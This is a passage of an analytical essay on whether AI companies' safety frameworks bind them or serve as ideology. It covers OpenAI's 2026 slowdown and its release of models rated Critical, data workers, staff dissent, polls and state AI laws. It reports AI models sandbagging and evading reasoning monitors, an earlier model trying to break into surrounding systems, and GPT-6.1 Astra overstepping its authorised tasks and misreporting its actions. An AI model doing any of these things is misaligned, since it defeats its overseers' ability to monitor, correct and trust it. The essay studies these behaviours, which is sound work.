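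A careless rival could also lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards even if OpenAI never used the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers four things, including the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight the group gives this risk.

OpenAI does not appear to have used it so far. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would release its first model rated Critical, it defended the decision by describing its own safeguards and did not cite what rivals were doing. Anthropic's version 3.0 also has a provision that works in the other direction, promising a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if Anthropic can do so at a similar cost.

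### The slowdown of August 2026

OpenAI's framework includes a rule on halting development at the Critical level. It also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk while the company is developing a Critical-level model, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI slowed down because of a security incident involving an unreleased model and because it concluded, on the night of 6 August, that it could not rule out the Critical level for another model, Astra, which had played no part in the incident.

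Shortly after the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was also pausing work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, while allowing the rest to continue.

In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI gave both events as reasons for slowing down, but by September it was describing the two-week pause as a response to the incident. Although the pause was the most dramatic measure, a company with no framework might also have stopped training after such a security failure. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the framework had an effect, since Astra had not harmed anyone and OpenAI restricted it because of what it might be able to do.

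OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. The run was on hold by 18 August and restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical. The largest run was already under way again by the time the rule on halting development clearly applied, though OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

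OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. In its new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

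The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it covers, where inference means running a model to produce output. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If half of OpenAI's computing power went on monitored inference, the monitoring would use 10 per cent of the total. OpenAI has not published the actual share. Still, the monitoring is a continuing expense, whereas a pause ends, and OpenAI added it although its framework did not specify any such system.

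OpenAI gave up time and computing power when it slowed Astra, but it did not offer to abandon the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI would eventually release it. Axios also thought the slowdown might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

### Releasing a model rated Critical

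When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in May 2026, it described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September under version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, and the announcement that Astra was Critical linked to that version.

By then, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI proposed written safety arguments before any major reinforcement learning run continued, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, it released another model it rated Critical, GPT-6.2 Astra. Version 2 of the framework appears to have governed this release too, since no successor is known.

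The public evidence on GPT-6 Astra shows that OpenAI followed some parts of the framework more clearly than others.

| What version 2 called for | What OpenAI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused some work and introduced stricter controls, but published no general Critical standard | Unclear |
| Sufficiently minimize the risk during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring | Only OpenAI could judge |
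| Assess the safeguards before release | Sent a Safeguards Report to the Safety Advisory Group, after which leadership found the safeguards sufficient | Yes, as a procedure |
| Publish the test results and reasons for release | Published a long system card | Largely |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Began the rewrite after Astra approached the level | No |

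The rule on halting development is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI must stop only until it has specified a suitable standard, which it can do whenever it likes, without publishing the standard or getting anyone else's approval. The requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk is more demanding, but it depends on OpenAI's judgement.

There was evidence for that judgement. In a test that tried to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, the models could try to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Four private organisations also tried to defeat Astra's safeguards and found no trick serious enough to meet their criteria, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

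When OpenAI told Astra to underperform secretly on a test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100 per cent for Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to hide its abilities in this way, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had limited time and could not complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent.

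One response the framework lists for a model that can undermine its safeguards is to require a case for the safeguards that holds up despite that ability. OpenAI answered that Astra evaded monitoring mostly when told to, and behaved better than Sol overall. That is a reason to expect less misbehaviour, but it doesn't restore the monitoring. In one test, merely telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it reveal less. A second monitor, which could also see Astra's actions, still caught every attack in that test. The internal Safeguards Report may deal with these problems more fully, but OpenAI published only a summary.

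OpenAI rated Astra as having reached the threshold, although it could have cited outside test results as a reason for a lower rating. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI relied instead on its own experts, who watched Astra find previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and build working attacks on both.

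This is better conduct than Eskrigge's, the mill owner who acquitted another owner of using a shift scheme that Eskrigge used himself. But the rating also had milder consequences for OpenAI than it would have had if Critical meant that OpenAI could not release the model. As Karnofsky argued about Anthropic's rewrite, staff find it easier to admit that a model is dangerous when the consequences are milder.

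### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised tasks, and the other tested whether it reported its actions properly.

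Here OpenAI gave up a finished or nearly finished product. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, a valuable ability. But OpenAI had other models to sell, including GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, which it had launched that same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 29 September, it added a description of "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, to its system card. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI therefore went without an upgrade for some weeks but kept its place in the market.

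It is also unclear which rule OpenAI was following. Version 2 mentions deception in an example of how a developer might argue that a model is safe, but sets no pass mark for alignment tests. Outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether the same results would lead OpenAI to stop the next model. If a rule did require the decision, it was probably an internal one that OpenAI could change without outsiders noticing.

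Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. If OpenAI was free to release the model, its decision not to is a sign of real caution, but it also means the public was relying on caution it had no right to insist on.

Anthropic's pause of 30 November is similar. The company stopped general releases of new advanced models nine months after removing its promise to pause. A developer can evidently restrain itself without a published rule requiring it, so restraint alone is weak evidence that its published rules constrain it.

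### Other reasons to stop

OpenAI had several reasons to slow down in August that were unrelated to keeping a promise. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models in the security incident had also broken into parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Any business would want to repair that before continuing. Another incident could have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and made customers and officials trust it less.

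Product quality plausibly explains why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants it to follow instructions and report honestly on what it has done, so an agent that does neither is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI might have made the same decision even if it had never published anything about catastrophic risk.

Product quality explains the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra less well, because they made the product worse for many honest customers. OpenAI warned users that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also limited who could use the model's strongest abilities at launch. Fear of liability could still account for these measures, because a company can lose more from one disastrous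 attack than from many irritated users.

OpenAI may also have had a political motive. In the same policy paper, it called for "pacing the frontier" through collective action by AI developers and government intervention. A company that wants others to slow down is more persuasive if it has done so itself. OpenAI had not yet published detailed proposals on pacing, so its general support for restraint, like that of the potters who asked for a factory law, does not show which rules it would accept.

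Reputation is the hardest motive to separate from the framework's effect, because the framework is supposed to work through it. Karnofsky expects companies to try to meet a published standard because failing would be embarrassing. If OpenAI restricted Astra because ignoring its own Critical threshold would have looked bad, then the framework bound the company through concern for its reputation. If leaving Astra unrestricted would have looked equally bad without the framework, because of the recent security incident, then the framework deserves no credit for the restriction.

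The incident and the finding about Astra came so close together that outsiders cannot separate their effects with much confidence. A company's response to a dangerous test result would be much better evidence if there had been no recent scandal and a rival were about to launch. Internal records could also help, particularly if they showed that OpenAI staff had wanted to continue some work with Astra but gave it up because of the framework.

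### A rule its author can rewrite

OpenAI and Anthropic can both change their frameworks, but a published rule is harder to abandon than a promise made only to oneself. Employees may object to a change, journalists may report it, and customers or officials may trust the company less.

A company will keep a rule of this kind as long as breaking or rewriting it would cost more than obeying it. Suppose a halt costs a company $50 million a week, and rewriting the rule would cost it $300 million in lost trust. If the company cares only about money, it will keep the rule when it expects the halt to last less than six weeks, and rewrite it when it expects a longer one. If public anger doubled the cost of rewriting, that threshold would rise to twelve weeks.

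This model fits the main episodes fairly well. OpenAI accepted delays of a few weeks, while Anthropic removed a promise that could have stopped its work indefinitely. The model also fits Marx's claim that factory legislation stopped where it would have threatened capital itself. But the evidence comes from two companies and a handful of decisions. Because the delays were at OpenAI and the removed promise was Anthropic's, anyone updating the odds after each event should estimate them separately for each company.

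Rewriting a safety framework can strengthen it. OpenAI's statements in August and September describe stronger monitoring and stricter alignment tests than its framework required, and a new version might make these firm rules. A company can't reasonably be expected to follow an outdated text when it has found better safeguards. But OpenAI applied new standards before it published a framework containing them, so readers could see many of the measures it chose but could not compare them with a standard fixed in advance.

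A company could make its rules harder to escape, and still be able to improve them, by applying stricter rules at once but weaker ones only to models it has not yet begun to train. It would then have to weaken a rule before it knew which product the rule would delay. Anthropic narrowed its security requirement eight days before launching Claude Opus 4. Under such a provision, the change would not have applied to that model.

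## Whether workers, staff and the public are persuaded

A rule may reassure people even if the company can rewrite it. For the charge of ideology to hold, though, a framework must mislead people into accepting deployment that harms them, and their acceptance must help deployment continue. Marx wanted to explain why workers put up with their position, so it matters which workers are at issue and what they think.

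### Whose alienation

Three groups could be at issue: the data workers who help train models and moderate content, employees in other industries who use AI or may lose their jobs to it, and the developers' own staff. Marx's four separations fit some of these groups better than others.

| Separation from | Data workers | Employees whose work AI changes or replaces | Developers' staff |
|---|---|---|---|
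| The product | Their labels and ratings improve a model that someone else owns | The employer already owned what they made, and AI may now make it without them | The company owns the model, which now does part of their research |
| The activity of working | Someone else sets the tasks, the pace and the standard | AI may take over the drudgery or the interesting part | The company decides what to build, but many care about the work |
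| Human nature | They use their judgement, mainly to earn a living | Checking a machine's output may leave less room for skill | Poor fit, because the work is creative and some believe in its purpose |
| Other people | They compete for tasks | They compete for fewer jobs | They race against staff at rival companies, but also organise with them |

Marx's account fits data workers most closely. Like the product of Marx's worker, their ratings can strengthen their employer's position, because the ratings may improve a model until it no longer needs them. But an employer could end many of the harms that data workers report, such as low pay, without ending alienation.

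The four separations describe someone at work, so they hardly apply to people who lose their jobs. Marx treated the unemployed separately in *Capital*, as a reserve of workers whose need for jobs holds down everyone's wages. People who keep their jobs may become more or less alienated, depending on which tasks AI takes over. Their employer usually decides that, so a promise of retraining would probably do more to reconcile them to AI than a developer's safety framework would.

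Developers' staff fit Marx's theory worst. Marx's worker feels at home only when not working. But Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, that its mission had been "central to our lives". Their dismissal also showed that the company controlled the work. At Anthropic, employees will receive a special class of shares with votes on a few matters and no right to profits, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. A single share held by the co-founders' company will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters.

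Many of these employees fear a catastrophe, which is a different harm from alienation. A company could prevent every catastrophe its safety framework covers and still employ alienated workers.

### What data workers report

Nineteen data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany have studied their own workplaces for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which the workers choose the questions. Its method follows a tradition dating back to a questionnaire Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. For one of these studies, *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge made a documentary about how conditions at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, led workers to form the African Content Moderators Union in 2023.

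Kenyan workers have continued to organise. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes the Data Labelers Association's campaign against low pay for training AI, moderating content and working behind sex chatbots. *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa) reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking redress for what they call exploitative conditions. On 2 December, *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported on Data Workers United, a new initiative to link such campaigns across countries.

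American data workers have similar complaints. The Communications Workers of America report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the union's Alphabet branch produced with the advocacy group TechEquity, covers low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation standards. It also lists training AI to automate jobs among the technology's risks. The workers did value the work's flexibility and how easy it was to get.

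Unions, campaigners and journalists gathered this evidence, and discontented workers are more likely to talk to them, so it cannot show what proportion of data workers are unhappy. It does show that many of them can say exactly what is wrong with their position. Unpaid training is easier to see than the unpaid hours in Marx's wage example, because workers can count the time it takes, just as a peasant under the corvée could count the days worked for the lord.

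These workers don't seem reconciled to their situation, and nothing in their complaints suggests that safety frameworks affect whether they keep working. Their need for an income explains well enough why they do. As Markus points out, workers can bargain over wages and still take wage labour for granted, but they did so long before safety frameworks existed.

A framework might instead mislead the people who use the models. Dachwitz writes that data workers remain invisible, and The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) argues that multinational companies should be accountable for these workers' wellbeing. If customers assumed that a developer had treated its data workers well because its model was found to be safe, they would make the kind of mistake Marx's theory describes. The mistake would help explain why customers buy the product, but not why the data workers put up with their conditions.

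### Staff who object and staff who stay

Staff at AI companies know much more about the frameworks, and some have objected in public. The Hill reported that in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of whom signed anonymously, complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public about risks. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees have urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

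*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published by AI company employees on 28 July, was the largest protest but a milder one. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures.

By the first evening, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed the open letter, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these estimates, which are rough because they rely on LinkedIn for the size of each workforce. Anthropic's share may be higher because the company attracts people who worry about AI, or because its employees feel safer signing.

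Signing the statement was not necessarily an act of dissent. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed too. The statement also fits the companies' argument that none of them can usefully stop alone, so an employee could sign it and go back to building the next model without inconsistency.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of AI research there and at OpenAI, and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to win the race because no rival would act as responsibly.

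Two senior colleagues who stayed agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was greater than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees in more senior positions were more concerned. He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

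Hubinger and Marks clearly do not believe that Anthropic's safety framework has the danger under control. If a belief keeps people like them at work, it is probably the belief that their company will do less harm than whoever would take its place. That belief justifies working on the technology without hiding the danger.

Safety commitments could support that belief among employees by visibly distinguishing their company from its rivals. Employees would be misled if they overestimated the difference, or if they forgot that all the companies might slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that more than a thousand of them remember that possibility.

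### Recruiting and keeping staff

Some evidence suggests that a reputation for safety helps with recruitment. The State of AI, an industry news site, reports that Coxon joined Anthropic because of this reputation, citing his interview with the Wall Street Journal. He told the newspaper that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can), argues that Anthropic needs to appear to share its employees' values to keep their loyalty.

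Coxon is only one case, and he left despite the reputation that had attracted him. The forum post identifies a motive but not an effect. Resignations around 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, would be better evidence. If that promise had kept people at the company, departures should have risen afterwards by more than at other developers. The resignations that Barrett reported came more than a week before the change, so they were not a reaction to its publication.

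Researchers could estimate the effect in dollars by offering AI engineers pairs of imaginary jobs that differ in salary and in whether the company has promised to delay unsafe models. If the engineers were as willing to take $280,000 with the promise as $300,000 without it, the promise would be worth $20,000 a year to the employer for each recruit. Repeating the experiment with a warning that the company could withdraw the promise would show how much of that value depended on engineers mistakenly thinking it was binding.

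Commitments can also give staff a standard to hold their employer to, and a company that recruits people by promising safety may end up with employees who insist on it. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending such work, and they asked their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

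The three researchers denied leaking information or knowingly breaking the company's rules on working with outsiders. They also said their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to speak. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reported this worry. If the researchers are right, the remaining staff's silence is poor evidence of acceptance, for much the same reason that the petitions mill owners extorted from their workers in 1848 were.

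### A wary public that keeps using AI

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent thought it was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly, the polling centre AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too quickly, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. The same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

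Americans also worry about work. In March, seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). He worried most about losing his job to trucks that drive themselves day and night. None of the three developers' frameworks offers him reassurance about that.

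More than a billion people use AI. Surveys in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) show that use in the United States grew quickly during 2025.

| Share of US adults | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily in their personal lives | 14% | 21% |
| Never use AI in their personal lives | 51% | 38% |
| Use AI daily at work | 15% | 23% |
| Never use AI at work | 58% | 45% |

Americans' opinion of AI has not improved as they have used it more. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about one in four Americans used a chatbot every day, but that more adults expected AI to affect them and society negatively than positively. Quinnipiac's March poll found that use had increased while opinions had worsened.

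Use of AI is weak evidence of approval, because people can benefit from it while wishing that everyone had less of it. A student who gives up chatbots loses their help but has little effect on the developer.

Safety frameworks may have reassured some people even though distrust remains. If 74 per cent of Americans would have thought AI was developing too quickly without the frameworks, the poll's figure of 64 per cent would mean that the frameworks had reassured one adult in ten. Someone might also object to the pace of AI in general but accept a particular model because its developer had tested it.

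Polls are more useful for judging whether deployment depends on public acceptance. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but the companies have kept releasing models. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. Sixty-seven per cent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. Deployment in the United States therefore does not seem to require most people to feel reassured.

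Marx's theory might still require the public not to feel too alarmed. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development but not to stop it. The safety frameworks may have helped to keep their demands moderate, but hopes of scientific progress could have had the same effect. People who feel reassured should be less interested in outside control, yet 86 per cent of respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies. That is evidence against widespread reassurance, but only weak evidence of political pressure, because agreeing with a pollster is much easier than campaigning for a law.

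Companies that talk about safety may even frighten people. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk rose sharply after Coxon's resignation and chief executives' calls for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) suggested that Amodei's repeated warnings might be part of his industry's problem with public trust.

### Measuring the effect of a commitment

Researchers could measure a commitment's effect directly by comparing people who have seen it with similar people who have not. The four-group experiment described earlier does this, and its invented results show how many people it would need. In those results, the list of omissions lowered acceptance by 11 points more among people who had read the framework than among those who had not.

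With n people in each group, the standard error of that difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is about √(0.97 / n). Here 0.97 is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups, where p is the share of each group that accepts the release. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting an 11-point difference would therefore take about 630 people per group, or 2,500 in all, slightly more than AP-NORC interviewed. If the real difference were half as large, researchers would need four times as many people, so a small study that found no effect would be weak evidence that there is none.

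To make the experiment more realistic, one group should read only a news report that the company tested the model under its safety framework, since hardly anyone reads a whole framework. Another group should read an equally polished company text on another subject, because any well-written corporate document might raise acceptance. Researchers could also offer participants a real petition for stricter rules. If people who had read the framework were less likely to sign, that would suggest reassurance can weaken political pressure as well as change opinions.

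### Customers, investors and legislators

The companies may care more about a few audiences whose decisions affect them directly, such as business customers. According to Fortune, Amodei's emphasis on safety has helped assure corporate buyers that Anthropic's models are less risky than its competitors'. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while neglecting ordinary harms such as chatbot errors. But a business that buys Claude for its safeguards may be right about them, and its managers do not need a view on whether the AI industry treats workers fairly.

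Anthropic's S-1 bluntly warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. These warnings are extraordinary for a share offering, though mild compared with what Hubinger wrote. They deserve more weight than warnings in an essay because a company can be sued for misleading investors in such a document. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing still plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

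The S-1's first page also presents Anthropic's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to the company's brand and treats a safety failure mainly as a business risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and loss of customers' trust. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

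Investors can buy the shares without holding a false belief, because they can take the warning seriously and still expect a profit. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be no worse for a shareholder than for anyone else, so refusing to invest would offer little protection.

Legislators have more power to stop a release, and some are not reassured. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws called recent behaviour by AI models alarming and "a warning shot". They had already chosen to regulate AI, so their reaction is weak evidence of what other legislators think. De and colleagues found that some officials repeat the companies' talking points, which suggests that other legislators may be easier to persuade. To find out, researchers would need to check whether officials had dropped or weakened a proposal because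 they trusted a framework.

If these are the main audiences, the frameworks resemble the beliefs that Abercrombie, Hill and Turner described, which helped unite a dominant class but had little influence on everyone else. The frameworks might help executives, investors and officials feel justified in what they are doing. They would not explain why a data worker in Nairobi or a truck driver in Minnesota puts up with it, which is what Marx's theory was supposed to explain.

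The theory is more useful for understanding the developers' own staff. They have scarce skills and could slow deployment by leaving, so their acceptance matters more than that of most users. Some believe the technology could kill everyone and that they should help build it anyway, because their employer is more careful than its rivals. That belief serves the company's interest and helps deployment continue. But it would be ideological only if it were also misleading, which depends on how careful the company really is and whether its presence makes its rivals slow down or speed up.

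## Why the commitments are written and rewritten

The fourth claim in the charge of ideology is that misleading reassurance helps explain why companies wrote their safety frameworks, or why they keep them in their present form. A framework might reassure legislators or a company's own staff and still exist for some other reason. Internal drafts would be the best evidence, but the companies keep those private. Still, much of the frameworks' history is public, and other causes explain a good deal of it.

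### Advocates, rivals and summit deadlines

The idea for the commitments came from people who wanted to restrain AI development. METR promoted it, Anthropic adopted it first, and Anthropic's rivals followed. OpenAI still credits METR's original proposal in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

Governments then gave the companies deadlines. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, British officials encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the following one, held in Paris in February 2025. Google had released its first framework a few days before Seoul. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs within about a week of the Paris summit, and their promise to governments to publish by then is enough to explain the timing.

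One reason governments wanted developers to publish safety commitments, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, was that transparency can increase public trust, "a significant driver of AI adoption". The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists promoting the "uptake" of trustworthy AI among its objectives, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

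This is direct evidence that people wanted safety documents partly because they would make deployment more acceptable. But the people who stated this motive were officials, and they hoped the public would trust AI because outsiders could check it. Such trust isn't misleading if the checks work. The evidence is therefore stronger for the view that frameworks are meant to legitimise deployment than for the view that they are ideology.

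Another reason the frameworks resemble one another is that developers can start from a template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has placeholders for a developer to fill in, and draws mainly on the European code and partly on METR's own survey of what companies had already published. A company that starts from a template will produce a familiar-looking document even if nobody there has considered which phrases reassure people. Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations adopting respectable procedures would predict this.

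### What the law now requires

Since 2025, laws have required developers to publish some of these documents. The simplest of these laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them.

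New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same requirements as California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's.

In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. Companies that sign it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

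| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must have a framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
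| What the public sees | The framework, and a report on each new model | The same | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce the risks |
| What officials see | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours; a statement of who owns the company | The unredacted framework; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

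Neither American law sets the capability thresholds or the acceptable level of risk. The developer decides both, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules. The developer can also change those rules if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security requirement eight days before a launch, and California's law would not have prevented this.

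The American penalties are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of $1 million is therefore a weak reason to accept even a day's delay, though a developer could commit several violations, and the bad publicity might hurt it more than the fines. The European penalties are much larger. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion, and the European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But enforcement takes staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

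California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The ban could therefore apply to a company that deliberately hid a danger, but would be less likely to apply to one whose staff sincerely believed a flattering summary, which is the case Engels called ideology.

### One document for regulators, another for everyone else

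Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to these laws by writing a second document. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major developer to set out how it would follow SB 53, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, its "voluntary safety policy".

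OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed on 28 May 2026. It is OpenAI's framework under California law and the public summary of the framework that the European code requires. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

The law changed what OpenAI wrote. The new document, written for regulators, follows California's definition and includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far smaller than the catastrophes covered by OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, though OpenAI calls its work on this danger "exploratory" and has set no risk levels for it. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

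Some of the strictest promises are missing from the compliance documents. OpenAI's rule to halt development at the Critical level appears only in the Preparedness Framework. California penalises a developer for failing to comply with its own "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated a separate compliance document as that framework, so breaking the halting rule would probably not in itself violate the law. A court could disagree, because the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

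Anthropic's promise to pause shows why the separation matters. In December 2025 the company wrote that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning the transparency practices that responsible ones already followed. The promise to pause was part of the voluntary policy, not one of those practices, and Anthropic dropped it less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

Companies have an ordinary reason to divide their commitments in this way. A lawyer would advise against putting a demanding promise into a document that the state can enforce, and OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. People who hear that the law makes AI companies obey their safety frameworks could still wrongly assume that this covers every promise the companies have published. Both companies state plainly that they have two documents, though few people are likely to read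 either.

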